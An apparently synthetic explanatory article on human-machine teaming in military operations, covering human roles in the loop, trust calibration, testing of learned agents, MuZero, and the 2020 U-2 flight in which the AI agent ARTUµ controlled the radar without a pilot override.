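# Human-machine teaming in military operations: building trust and testing AI that shares control of sensors and weapons

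## What it means for a person and an AI to share control

In human-machine teaming, a person and a partly autonomous system divide a task and depend on each other's work. Armed forces are trying it out on radars, fighters, drones and weapons. In December 2020, an AI called ARTUµ controlled the radar on a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft while a pilot flew the plane. The agent is the software that chooses the system's actions, as distinct from the aircraft or sensor it controls. An aircraft may behave quite differently after engineers load a new agent, even if they change nothing else.

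A person and a machine are a team, rather than a person with a tool, when each depends on the other. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 report by a US National Academies committee, gives the example of an infantry soldier, who may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map without forming a team with any of them. The committee added that team members need not have equal authority. Critics of the word "teammate" include the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who doubts that designers can build machines that live up to it, expects it to mislead users, and prefers "supertools". The committee kept the word because it directs designers towards coordination and mutual back-up, but acknowledged that AI systems at the time fell well short of good teammates. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) had also judged in *Trusted Partners* that existing military systems were still largely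 tools.

### Remote control, autopilots and advice

Remote control is the easiest related arrangement to distinguish from shared control. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, defines a remotely operated platform as one that an operator somewhere else actively controls, so a person still does the flying. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* describes a different arrangement, used in a flight in October 2026. The pilot of a crewed F-22 fighter sent broad tactical instructions to an uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft, one of a class of jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly under the direction of crewed fighters. Software aboard the uncrewed jet turned the instructions into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Under remote control, the F-22 pilot would have had to fly both aircraft at once.

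An ordinary autopilot acts without constant input, but it follows fixed rules, so its user can know in advance what it will do. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot describes a flight without that certainty, the first in which the programme's autonomy software flew one of the collaborative combat aircraft. The software had to hold an altitude and an airspeed and work out which way to turn to stay inside a marked area. This would have been easy for an autopilot or a human, but the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot commanded a pre-planned heading to lower the risk of a collision. This was an override, in which the operator cancels or replaces a machine's decision while the machine is carrying it out.

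The line between teaming and autopilots is not sharp, and some writers ignore it. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* counts airline autopilots as an early form of teaming, along with MAGIC CARPET, a US Navy landing aid that makes small adjustments while the pilot holds the flight path. Predictability still seems the more useful way to tell them apart, since most of the trouble with agents begins when their behavior becomes unpredictable.

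Sources also differ on whether "teaming" includes AI that only gives advice, such as software that tags objects in surveillance imagery for an analyst. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) argues that it does. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves out decision aids that do not physically act. The narrower definition is more useful for sensors and weapons, because bad advice does no harm until somebody acts on it, whereas an AI-controlled aircraft may be well into a bad turn before anyone notices.

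### Three roles for the person

People who write about military autonomy usually sort systems by what the human does. The person may approve each action ("in the loop"), watch the machine act and stop it if necessary ("on the loop"), or play no part once the system is running ("out of the loop").

A pilot and an AI agent searching for missile launchers can divide control of the aircraft's radar in three ways. With the pilot in the loop, the agent proposes the next patch of ground to scan, and the radar stays where it is until the pilot agrees. With the pilot on the loop, the agent moves the radar without waiting for approval, but the pilot can take back control. With the pilot out of the loop, the agent runs the radar from the moment the pilot starts it until the search is over. A poor choice of where to scan leaves a gap in the search, which may matter a great deal or not at all.

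Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses the Altius, an armed drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out its whole mission cycle by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, who supervises and intervenes if something goes wrong. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, users ran it with the operator in the loop, meaning the drone found a possible target and a person decided whether to attack. If nobody supervised the drone, the operator would be out of the loop. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably fits this last description. The person's role therefore depends on what designers and commanders allow the machine to do, not only on the hardware.

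Roles can also differ between functions of one aircraft and change during a flight. A pilot might fly by hand, supervise the radar and approve every weapon release. A handoff is the moment when control of a function passes from person to machine or back. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) describes a simple handoff used in July 2026 flights, in which a test pilot in the cockpit of a modified F-16 used a switch to move control between human and agent.

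The "loop" phrases are less precise than they sound. "Human in the loop" never appeared in US defence policy on autonomous weapons, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. "On the loop" is more confusing because it covers two quite different levels of human control. The Department of Defense's nearest category is a weapon whose operator can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "on-the-loop control" only for operations so fast or so numerous that a person isn't expected to catch an error beforehand and can only switch off or adjust the automation afterwards. A reader who sees the phrase in a brochure or policy statement should ask how much time the operator has to intervene.

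### Why armed forces want it

One reason to share control with a machine is that a single operator has too much to do. Landing on an aircraft carrier ordinarily takes hundreds of minute corrections. Brookings reports that the flight-control software MAGIC CARPET reduces the number to single digits, which lets the pilot attend to the position of the aircraft and the landing site. Analysts are overloaded too, because modern sensors produce far more data than people can filter. Handing work to machines can also take people out of danger. Konaev and colleagues cite an estimate from RAND, a US policy institute, that supply convoys would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk if soldiers rode in the lead truck and uncrewed vehicles followed.

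Speed is the other reason. Some US Navy ships carry defences that detect, track and fire on anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft without an order from a person, though a person can still override them, according to The Washington Times (2024). Israel's Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will go but leaves the decision to launch an interceptor to a human. In April 2026 the US military revised its doctrine for choosing targets, and it now expects to move from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Bloomberg reported the change in June, in a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said in the story that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

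These two reasons support different roles for the person. A machine that reduces workload by taking over small corrections leaves the person more attention for supervising it. But if the machine is there because the person is too slow, the person is probably too slow to correct it as well. Taken to its conclusion, the argument from speed favors removing the person from control entirely.

### Knowing when to step in

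Where a human stays involved, the operator must judge when to leave the machine alone and when to intervene, which is hard. Intervening too often throws away the machine's benefit, and intervening too late can lose an aircraft or kill the wrong people. Surprise is a poor reason to intervene, because an agent may have found a good solution that nobody anticipated. The test pilot in War on the Rocks had learned to stop any unexpected behaviour, which makes sense with an autopilot, where a surprise usually means a fault. But when the program AlphaGo played its 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, onlookers took it for a mistake, and it turned the game. A reliable machine doesn't make the judgement easier, since the operator of a system that fails once a year gets very little practice at noticing failures. The National Academies quote the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley on this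 "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the research on this judgement concerns trust. The field's most common definition, from John Lee and Katrina See, treats trust as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the operator's behaviour in accepting or rejecting the machine's action. Operators often rely on agents they trust, but not always. A pilot who is dodging a missile may leave the radar to an agent she distrusts because she has no attention to spare. Another may trust the agent completely and still check every scan because the rules require it. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer what operators think from a record of accepted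 actions, or predict from a questionnaire what they will do under fire. Konaev and colleagues note that researchers use both measures, and that some also record brain activity or facial expressions.

Armed forces need calibrated trust, which means that operators trust a system as much as its performance in the current conditions warrants. Overtrust leads operators to accept bad actions by the system, and undertrust leaves good equipment unused.

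The words "in the conditions at hand" matter in that definition because a machine can be more accurate in some conditions than in others. In a Brookings example, an operator hears that her machine is 90 percent accurate. Suppose the figure comes from a hundred trials, ninety in clear weather and ten in fog, and that the machine succeeded in every clear trial and failed in every foggy one. The figure is correct, but an operator who relies on it will slightly undertrust the machine in clear weather and badly overtrust it in fog.

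### Why learned behaviour is harder to test

Somebody has to find out about the fog before the operator does, and the difficulty depends on how the agent got its behaviour. Programmers may have written its rules by hand. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats such AI as "just software", with only the usual difficulties of testing software. Or the agent may have acquired its behaviour through machine learning, in which developers let a program work out a procedure from many examples, with corrections when it goes wrong. Agents that must make a series of choices are usually trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with points for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. A radar agent might gain points for each launcher it finds in a simulator and lose points for each one it misses,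 over many simulated flights.

Suppose an aircraft must stay inside a patrol area, and a programmer has written the rule "if the boundary is less than five kilometres ahead, turn left". A tester can read that line, try the aircraft at four kilometres and at six, and have good reason to expect it to follow the rule at other distances. A learned agent contains no such line. Its behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, and individual parameters generally have no plain meaning. Small changes in the input can also change the output. Success at four and six kilometres is therefore weaker evidence about five, and there are far too many combinations of position, speed, weather and enemy action to test them all.

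Reinforcement learning makes testing harder because the tester has no set of correct answers to check against. Each photograph given to a labeling program has a right label, but whether a left turn in the middle of a patrol was right depends on everything that happens afterwards. Human experience is also a poor guide to where an agent will have trouble. The test pilot in War on the Rocks gives the example of a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot easily adjusts the route, but an agent faces a sharp increase in the number of options and may cut the corner to cover more ground. An agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might even adapt more easily to a different mission than to the same mission in an area of a different shape.

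When hand-written software is updated, an engineer can see which lines have changed and aim new tests at them. When developers retrain an AI agent, any part of its behaviour may have shifted, and Brookings warns that earlier test results may no longer apply. The Department of Defense has concluded that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Testers can still learn a good deal about such software, but they have to generalise from a sample of situations, and the reliability of their conclusions depends on how closely that sample matches the conditions of the war.

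That match is one reason US practice separates developmental from operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and check that a system meets its specification. Operational testing checks whether the system works in its mission, and *Title 10 US Code* requires it to involve "typical military users" and "realistic combat conditions". For the radar agent, a developmental test might measure how quickly it points the antenna at the right patch of ground. In an operational test, evaluators would have to find out whether a tired squadron pilot locates more launchers with the agent than without it, and whether that pilot notices when the agent goes wrong.

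The second question is about the pair, so it can't be answered by testing the pilot and the agent separately. Each may behave differently when they work together. The Department of Defense acknowledged in September 2025 that its models and measures for such teams were not yet comprehensive or mature. Early flights can only partly fill this gap. When the collaborative combat aircraft made its inappropriate turn, the person supervising it was a test pilot with a subject-matter expert on call, so the flight could not show what a squadron pilot without that expert would have done.

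## The 2020 U-2 flight in which an AI ran the radar

U-2 pilots fly at high altitude in spacesuits, and the aircraft is known for being hard to land. Popular Science's *An AI just copiloted a U-2 spyplane for the very first time* pointed out that an AI could help by taking over some of the pilot's tasks. On 15 December 2020, the US Air Force tried out an AI agent called ARTUµ on a practice reconnaissance mission at Beale Air Force Base in California. The pilot was a major whom the Air Force identified only by the call sign "Vudu". The agent's name, pronounced "R2", refers both to the robot R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and to MuZero (or µZero), the game-playing program that the Air Force adapted to make it.

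### How MuZero plans

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, introduced MuZero in 2019. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level, but its programmers had to supply the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at these games without being given the rules and set a record across 57 Atari video games.

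A program ordinarily needs a game's rules to look ahead. AlphaZero used them to work out what the board would look like after each possible move. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules, a model made of three connected functions. The first turns what the program has observed, such as the last few board positions, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any points the action scores. The third uses a hidden state to estimate how many points are still to come and which actions look promising. MuZero can apply the second function repeatedly to try out a long sequence of actions without taking any of them in the real game.

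The model leaves out whatever doesn't affect the score. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *MuZero*, compare this to taking an umbrella. Knowing that the umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the game, as long as it leads to good predictions. David Silver, who led the DeepMind team, called it an "internal fiction" in an interview for Kahn (2020), *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I.* People testing a radar agent of this type therefore can't simply look inside it to find out where it expects the launchers to be.

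MuZero chooses its moves with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows a branch of possible actions until it reaches a position it hasn't yet considered. It estimates how good that position is, then uses the estimate to update the average score of every action along the branch. It does this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari games. At each fork in a branch, it takes the action with the highest total of:

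average score so far + 1.25 × first impression × √(visits to all actions) ÷ (1 + visits to this action)

The average score is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the "first impression" is the third function's estimate of how promising the action looks. The multiplier rises very slightly as the search goes on. The first part of the sum favours actions that have done well so far, while the second favours actions that the search has hardly tried and shrinks as visits to an action add up. When the search ends, MuZero picks its real move according to how often it visited each option.

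MuZero trains on its own games. It stores what it observed, what it did, what it scored and how the search divided its visits among possible actions. It then replays short stretches of these games through the model, five steps at a time, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the predicted points better match the points scored, the predicted value of a position better matches later results, and the initial estimates of which actions are best better match how the search divided its visits. Better initial estimates improve the next search, which gives the model better examples to learn from. In two-player games, MuZero plays against earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve along with it.

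Some features of the 2019 program, MuZero, fit a radar search poorly. Its model predicts a single outcome for each action, but a radar that sweeps over a launcher may either detect it or miss it. Schrittwieser and colleagues also noted that their method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker, and a search for launchers that an enemy is trying to hide has the same problem. Silver told Kahn that he suspected MuZero could learn such games, but DeepMind hadn't tested it on them. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) lists later research that extended the method to environments with an element of chance, but that work came too late for the U-2 flight.

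Looking ahead also helps less when the learned model is less accurate. In Go, MuZero became much stronger when it had 50 seconds per move instead of a tenth of a second, a gain similar to the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. In the Atari games, extra planning stopped helping after about 100 simulated sequences, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model. Reconnaissance is probably more like Atari than Go in this respect.

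### Turning reconnaissance into a game

The U-2 Federal Laboratory, a small Air Force group at Beale that puts software developers and U-2 operators on the same team, made the adaptation. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, had challenged the laboratory to produce an AI copilot. *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks* (2020), an announcement from the 9th Reconnaissance Wing, which flies the U-2, dates the challenge to two months before the flight. A feature reposted by SD Québec (2021) dates it to mid-November, only a month before.

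The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton did much of the development. The company reported in *Booz Allen Helps U.S. Air Force Give Flight to AI Copilot* that the team took fewer than 40 days to get from the laboratory to the air. The team modified an open-source reinforcement learning algorithm, wrote two "sensor-sharing and control games" for the algorithm to learn from, built a web-based interface for the pilot to use in flight, and arranged the official approvals. The company didn't describe the rules of the games or what the pilot saw on the screen.

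Roper outlined the scoring in a January 2021 article, reproduced in ELE Times' *The Air Force Flew an AI Copilot on a U-2*. The agent gained points for finding enemy targets and lost them for missing targets or getting shot down, and the rules came more or less from physics. At first the agent treated enemy air defences as a threat to enemy aircraft too, a mistake that Roper thought no human would make. It learned otherwise after many simulated missions. The mistake is a bit worrying because an agent that starts with no common sense can unlearn only the mistakes that its simulator penalises.

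The published figures don't establish exactly how much practice the AI had. The Air Force's first announcement, U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot*, gives "over a half-million computer simulated training iterations". Roper wrote of a million simulated missions, and Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications* attributes to him a figure of more than a million over several weeks. These figures may be consistent, because over half a million could include a million, and an iteration may not be the same as a mission. When DeepMind trained MuZero on board games, for example, it counted a million training steps, each using 2,048 examples. Even a firm total would reveal little about how much the terrain, weather and enemy behaviour varied in the practice missions.

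### How the scoring sets the machine's caution

On this mission, the radar searched the ground for missile launchers and the sky for hostile aircraft. An agent that learns from points will divide its time between these tasks according to how many points each earns. The following example uses invented numbers because the Air Force's announcement didn't include the real ones.

Suppose the agent has to choose where to point the radar for the next few seconds. If it searches the ground, it has a 10 percent chance of finding a launcher, which earns 10 points. If it searches the sky, it has a 0.5 percent chance of spotting a fighter that would otherwise shoot down the U-2, which would lose the agent 100 points. On average, searching the ground is worth 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 points and searching the sky is worth 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 points, so the agent searches the ground.

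If the designers raise the penalty for being shot down to 300 points and change nothing else, searching the sky is worth 0.005 × 300 = 1.5 points, so the agent looks for fighters instead. Setting the penalty at 200 points makes the two options equal, which amounts to deciding that one U-2 is worth twenty launchers. How cautious the agent is depends on a number that its designers chose, perhaps months before the flight.

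The designers can also change the agent's caution unintentionally. MuZero learns roughly what each choice is worth from its practice missions rather than by doing these sums explicitly, so its estimates depend on how common fighters are in the simulator. If fighters appeared four times as often in the practice missions, searching the sky would be worth 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 points even at the original penalty. An agent trained in a nearly empty sky might search too little in a crowded one, even with a sensible penalty.

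The best choice will also change during a mission. Once the radar has covered the most likely hiding places, the chance of finding another launcher might fall to 4 percent. Searching the ground would then be worth only 0.4 points, and at the original penalty the agent would switch to searching the sky. A pilot watching this can't easily tell whether the agent has a good reason to switch. A pilot who thinks the agent undervalues the aircraft also can't easily correct that in flight, because training has built the weighting into the agent's parameters.

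### What happened in the air

The mission lasted about two and a half hours, according to Breaking Defense. Vudu took off with the AI playing no part in the flying. After takeoff, ARTUµ received control of the sensor in what the Air Force described as a "positive handoff", aviators' term for an explicit transfer that leaves no doubt about who has control. ARTUµ then searched for a simulated enemy's launchers while Vudu used the same radar to look for threatening aircraft.

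When the two uses competed, the AI decided between them. In a Popular Mechanics article quoted in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors* (2020), Roper wrote that ARTUµ "made final calls" on whether to hunt for missiles or protect the aircraft, and that the pilot, Vudu, had no override. Vudu had full control of the aeroplane but no say in how the radar's time was divided.

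Roper called ARTUµ the "mission commander", but Vudu told The Washington Post that the AI's role was "very narrow", that it did its tasks well and that "for the most part I was still very much the pilot in command". Both descriptions are defensible, because ARTUµ had final authority over one decision and little influence on anything else. But Vudu's description is more accurate, because "mission commander" suggests broader judgement than anyone claims the software had.

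The 9th Reconnaissance Wing went further than Roper's title and listed ARTUµ on the flight manifest as a pilot. Roper defended the choice in a briefing transcribed in Defense Writers Group's *Dr Will Roper* (2020). He thought people would expect weaknesses in an AI they regard as a pilot, but might assume the AI is infallible if they regard it as a system. Ben Shneiderman has nearly the opposite worry, that words like "teammate" mislead users. Nobody seems to have tested which of them is right about U-2 pilots.

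The AI also had an opponent, which the Air Force described as "another dynamic computer algorithm". Roper told reporters it was a fairly smart system that tried to thwart ARTUµ, but a month later he wrote that the team had had no "enemy Artuµ" to train against. These statements are compatible if the opposing program reacted to events but had not itself learned by playing against ARTUµ. It would still have been a much weaker test than MuZero faced in Go, where every improvement on one side produced a stronger opponent. An agent that trains against a program of fixed ability may learn only that program's patterns.

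Self-play was harder to arrange for reconnaissance than for Go because the two sides do different things. A Go program can play black or white with the same skills, but the side that hides launchers or jams radars needs its own actions and scoring, so somebody has to build and train a second agent. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, gave Breaking Defense another guess about the opposing algorithm. He suspected that it was a proven program used as a baseline and that both programs looked for the same targets. This fits poorly with the Air Force's description of a contest, but Gunzinger had little information.

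### Whether the radar could search for aircraft

The mission required one radar both to image the ground and to find aircraft, and it isn't clear that the U-2's radar can do both. Aviation Week identified the radar as the Advanced Synthetic Aperture Radar System, or ASARS, which makes images of the ground. According to Aviation Today, some of the 27 operational U-2s carried a version called ASARS-2A in the nose. The War Zone noted that U-2s don't typically carry a traditional radar for finding aircraft, although some have carried one in tests. It suggested that the latest version of ASARS might be able to find aircraft because its antennas can steer their beams electronically. Aviation Week reported, without raising this doubt, that Vudu used the radar to scan the sky.

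Booz Allen Hamilton's wording suggests another possibility, that ARTUµ sent some or all of its commands to a simulated radar aboard the aircraft. In that case, it wouldn't matter whether the real radar could find a fighter. A technologist at the company said that the team had enabled the AI "to emulate control of sensor systems", and the company later called the software a "proof-of-concept" and the mission "notional". But the Air Force said that ARTUµ "manipulated the sensor", and Roper said that it had complete control of the radar.

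The flight's significance depends on whether ARTUµ worked on real or simulated radar returns. Real returns contain clutter and errors that simulators reproduce imperfectly, so using them would have tested whether ARTUµ's training carried over to real conditions. A flight with simulated returns would mainly have shown that the software could run on a U-2 alongside a busy pilot, which is a more modest result.

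### The software breaker box

The laboratory had about a month to get an experimental AI approved for a crewed aircraft, and relied on containers to do so. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run and separates it from other software. The laboratory had already used Kubernetes, a widely used open-source tool for managing containers, to update a U-2's software in mid-flight that autumn. According to the feature that SD Québec reposted, it did so two days and 22 hours after Roper's challenge.

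Roper compared the arrangement to a household breaker box. Each switch either connects the AI to one of the aircraft's subsystems or cuts it off completely. On this flight the radar switch was on. Roper suggested that on a different mission, a pilot flying through a dense field of enemy radars might want to hand over the stick and rudder too. In his view, separating the subsystems made the software much easier to certify. Because a bad choice by the AI couldn't affect the flight controls, officials could approve the software without proving that every choice it might make was a good one.

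Accounts differ on which of the U-2's systems ARTUµ controlled. Roper wrote in his article that it controlled the radar and that its access to other subsystems was switched off. Two days later he told reporters that it also had complete control of navigation, and the Air Force likewise described it as responsible for "tactical navigation". Since Vudu was flying, the AI presumably worked out where the aircraft should go and left the steering to the pilot, but the published descriptions don't confirm this.

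Aviation Week reported that ARTUµ had no control over the aircraft's other sensors. Crews often use passive receivers, which pick up an enemy's transmissions, to decide where to point the radar. Without them, the AI may have performed worse than it could have. According to Aviation Week, the Air Force accepted this limit because it cared more at this stage about winning the pilot's trust than about getting the best performance from the software.

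Roper told the Defense Writers Group that the design turns a safety risk into a mission risk, which military officers know how to weigh. This seems right for the training flight, where ARTUµ could waste radar time but couldn't stall the aircraft. In a war, the two risks would be much harder to separate, because Roper let the AI decide how much radar time to spend on self-protection. An agent without access to the flight controls can still get the pilot killed by pointing the radar at the ground while a fighter approaches. The breaker box limits which equipment an agent can reach, but it doesn't ensure that the agent uses that equipment well.

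### Was it the first?

The Air Force announced the flight as the first with AI as "a working aircrew member onboard a military aircraft". Roper said the flight put AI safely in command of a US military system for the first time. Booz Allen more cautiously called it "one of the first known uses" of AI aboard a US military aircraft. *Air Force U-2 Surveillance Plane Flies First Mission with AI Copilot* (2020) reported Roper's belief that this was the first AI assistant on any military aircraft, but added that aircraft had carried smart algorithms for years.

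Drones are the main problem for the broader claim. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed autonomy software in a programme called CODE, and a General Atomics drone had recently flown with an AI pilot derived from it. (Aviation Week says the drone was an MQ-9B, while The War Zone describes a mock search by a stealthier model, the Avenger.) The automatic missile defences on some US Navy ships also look a lot like software in command of a military system. Roper's claim holds only if "AI" means something like software that learned its behaviour. The narrower claim, that ARTUµ was the first AI of this kind to share a pilot's work aboard a military aircraft, is more plausible, although a secret programme could have done it earlier.

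### The missing override

The lack of an override drew the sharpest criticism. *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* (Kahn, 2020) reports the objections of Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield and a spokesperson for Stop Killer Robots, who saw "a lot of red flags" in the test. He thought it was dangerous to give an AI the final say at all. The Air Force had presented the exercise as reconnaissance, but in the scenario it helped choose targets for a missile strike, and Sharkey thought it was only a small step from there to letting software direct lethal action. He also objected to the Air Force's talk of moving at "machine speed", which he said would make human oversight meaningless.

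An Air Force spokesman, Josh Benedetti, told The Washington Post that the designers deliberately left out a manual override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment". Sharkey called this disingenuous and saw the test as a sign that the military was moving toward aircraft that would choose and attack targets on their own. Roper wrote that the Air Force wasn't ready for fully autonomous aircraft because an adversary could trick the AI too easily, and that human pilots provided extra assurance.

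Benedetti's reason has some merit. If a pilot cancels every odd-looking decision, engineers never find out which of them would have worked, and letting them run carried little risk on a training flight where the AI controlled no weapons. But to learn much from this, the engineers would need to know when Vudu would have stepped in and whether doing so would have helped. A button that recorded the pilot's objections without overriding the AI would have been enough. The Air Force hasn't said that the team collected any data of this kind.

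Sharkey's "small step" was a prediction about where the technology would go, so the radar flight can't confirm or refute it. Later events partly fit it, since by October 2026 an uncrewed jet was carrying out simulated combat tasks, though on instructions from an F-22 pilot. Herbert "Hawk" Carlisle, a retired general who once ran Air Combat Command, was enthusiastic about the U-2 flight but told Breaking Defense that the real question was where a person needs to be in the loop, a concern fairly close to Sharkey's.

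DeepMind had signed a pledge against developing lethal autonomous weapons, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis had signed an open letter calling for a UN ban on them. The company told Kahn that it had no role in creating ARTUµ, had not licensed any technology to the Air Force, and learned of the project from the press. It declined to comment on the experiment. The Air Force could still use MuZero because DeepMind had published the method in 2019 along with pseudocode, an outline of the program that other developers can turn into working software.

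### What the Air Force published about the result

In its one-sentence account of the result, the U.S. Air Force said the pilot and the AI "successfully teamed to share the sensor and achieve the mission objectives", but it didn't say what the objectives were. Roper said that ARTUµ did "very well" against the opposing system, that it worked faster than people can, and that Vudu found it beneficial.

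The Air Force gave no figures to support these statements. It did not release the number of launchers in the scenario or the number that ARTUµ found, which are needed to calculate a detection rate, or the number of false alarms, which a fair assessment would also count. It also did not publish a comparison with a pilot who searched for the same launchers alone, or with a simple rule such as giving each task half of the radar's time. If the simple rule had found as many launchers, the learning would have added nothing. One successful flight couldn't establish how reliable the agent was, but a comparison would have shown whether it was useful that day.

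The Air Force published no measure of trust either. Researchers couldn't have inferred trust from Vudu's behaviour, because a pilot with no override has to accept the machine's decisions. They would have had to ask Vudu, ideally before and after the flight and about particular decisions. The closest public evidence is the remark to The Washington Post that the AI performed well.

Roper told the Defense Writers Group that pilots know from experience how far to rely on their aircraft's stealth, and that they would have to develop a similar instinct for AI. They would need to trust it "under conditions and risks that are understood", which is close to what researchers mean by calibrated trust. "We have none of that today," he said. He expected pilots to give an AI copilot more control when it was performing well and to take control back when an enemy was interfering with it. This requires an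 override, which ARTUµ's flight lacked.

### The electronic-warfare follow-on

In December 2020, three days after the flight, Roper said that the Air Force was starting work on a process to certify AI operators, as it already certified human ones. He was considering a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in which outsiders would try to defeat ARTUµ, and he expected the agent to fly on Skyborg, a planned family of cheap drones whose loss the Air Force could accept. Hitchens (2020), in *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot; Next Step Certifying Them Flight Ready*, also reported that Roper was confident the next crewed fighter would have an AI copilot.

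The January 2021 article added electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radars and resisting attempts to jam one's own. Roper called it a role "likely to see real-world missions in the near future". The laboratory would train the opponent that the first flight had lacked. One agent would learn to sense and the other to jam, and both would improve by competing over millions of simulated runs. This would have addressed the most obvious weakness in ARTUµ's training, but the agents would still have learned only the kinds of tricks that the simulator allowed. Real enemies have more options, and Roper had warned that the rules of war are far harder to work out than those of chess or Go.

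There seems to be no public result from the electronic-warfare agent. According to the feature that SD Québec reposted, the laboratory was working on another undisclosed project in February 2021, and that project may have been the agent. The top story on Air & Space Forces Magazine's ARTUµ page is still Everstine's *U-2 Flies with Artificial Intelligence as Its Co-Pilot* (2020), from the day after the flight. The work may have lapsed after Roper's term ended with the administration in January 2021. It may equally have continued in secret, since an air force has good reason not to reveal how its jammers learn.

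## Dividing authority, handing over control and taking it back

The designers of the U-2 flight used the breaker box to confine ARTUµ to the radar and chose to give the pilot no override. Anyone who builds a shared-control system faces the same choices, along with some that are easier to overlook. They must decide whose command takes priority when the pilot and the agent both try to use the radar, how the pilot knows that control has shifted, and what the aircraft does if the agent or its radio link fails.

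### What the agent may control

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, propose that people should make every moral decision, meaning any that affects human values such as safety or privacy. Machines may do the rest, such as moving from place to place. This rule is easy to apply to a guided torpedo, which only carries out a decision that people made at launch. It is harder to apply to an uncrewed boat ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat, because the boat's software has some freedom to interpret the order. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between these cases and leave the distinction to expert judgement.

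A sensor that both the pilot and the agent want to use needs its own rule for who controls it. The U-2's designers let the agent decide, but they could have let the pilot decide or had the two share the sensor's time. Suppose the radar works in ten-second cycles and the pilot always gets the last two seconds to search the sky. The sky then never goes unwatched for more than eight seconds, in which a fighter closing at 600 metres per second covers 4.8 kilometres. With that guarantee, the pilot has less need of an override, but the ground search loses a fifth of its radar time even when there are no fighters nearby.

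### Handing over and taking back

When two pilots share an aircraft, the one handing over control says that the other has the controls, the other confirms it, and the first repeats it, so that they never both think the other is flying. Handovers between a pilot and an AI agent need an equivalent. A switch like the one in the modified F-16 is quick, but its position shows only what the pilot asked for. A light that comes on once the flight computer is accepting the agent's commands is better evidence of who is flying. It also helps if the computer can refuse the handover, for instance when the aircraft is flying faster than it ever did in the agent's training.

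Grabbing the stick is the most natural way to take control back, but designers have to make sure that doing so disengages the automation. In April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was about to land at Nagoya in Japan when the first officer accidentally triggered the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed the control wheel forward to keep descending. On that aircraft, pushing the wheel didn't disconnect the autopilot in that mode, and it kept adjusting the tail to raise the nose. The aircraft eventually climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Designers can let any firm push disengage the agent if they accept that this will sometimes happen by accident.

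Another danger is mode confusion, in which an operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. French investigators thought this was the most likely cause of a crash near Strasbourg in 1992 that killed 87 people. The crew of an Air Inter Airbus A320 apparently meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast. An AI agent can cause this confusion even when the pilot has set everything correctly. If the agent can switch by itself between looking for launchers and looking for fighters, its task may change while the pilot looks away for ten seconds.

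Designers also have to plan for failure. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot can take over from a failed agent, ideally after an ordinary autopilot has held the aircraft level for a few seconds. An uncrewed aircraft that loses its radio link has no pilot, so its designers must decide beforehand whether it will carry on, circle or fly home. Enemies have good reason to cut the link. Van Diggelen and colleagues list jamming among the reasons armed forces want autonomy, but jamming that stops the operator's instructions also stops the operator from overriding the agent.

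### Fixed, shifting and blended control

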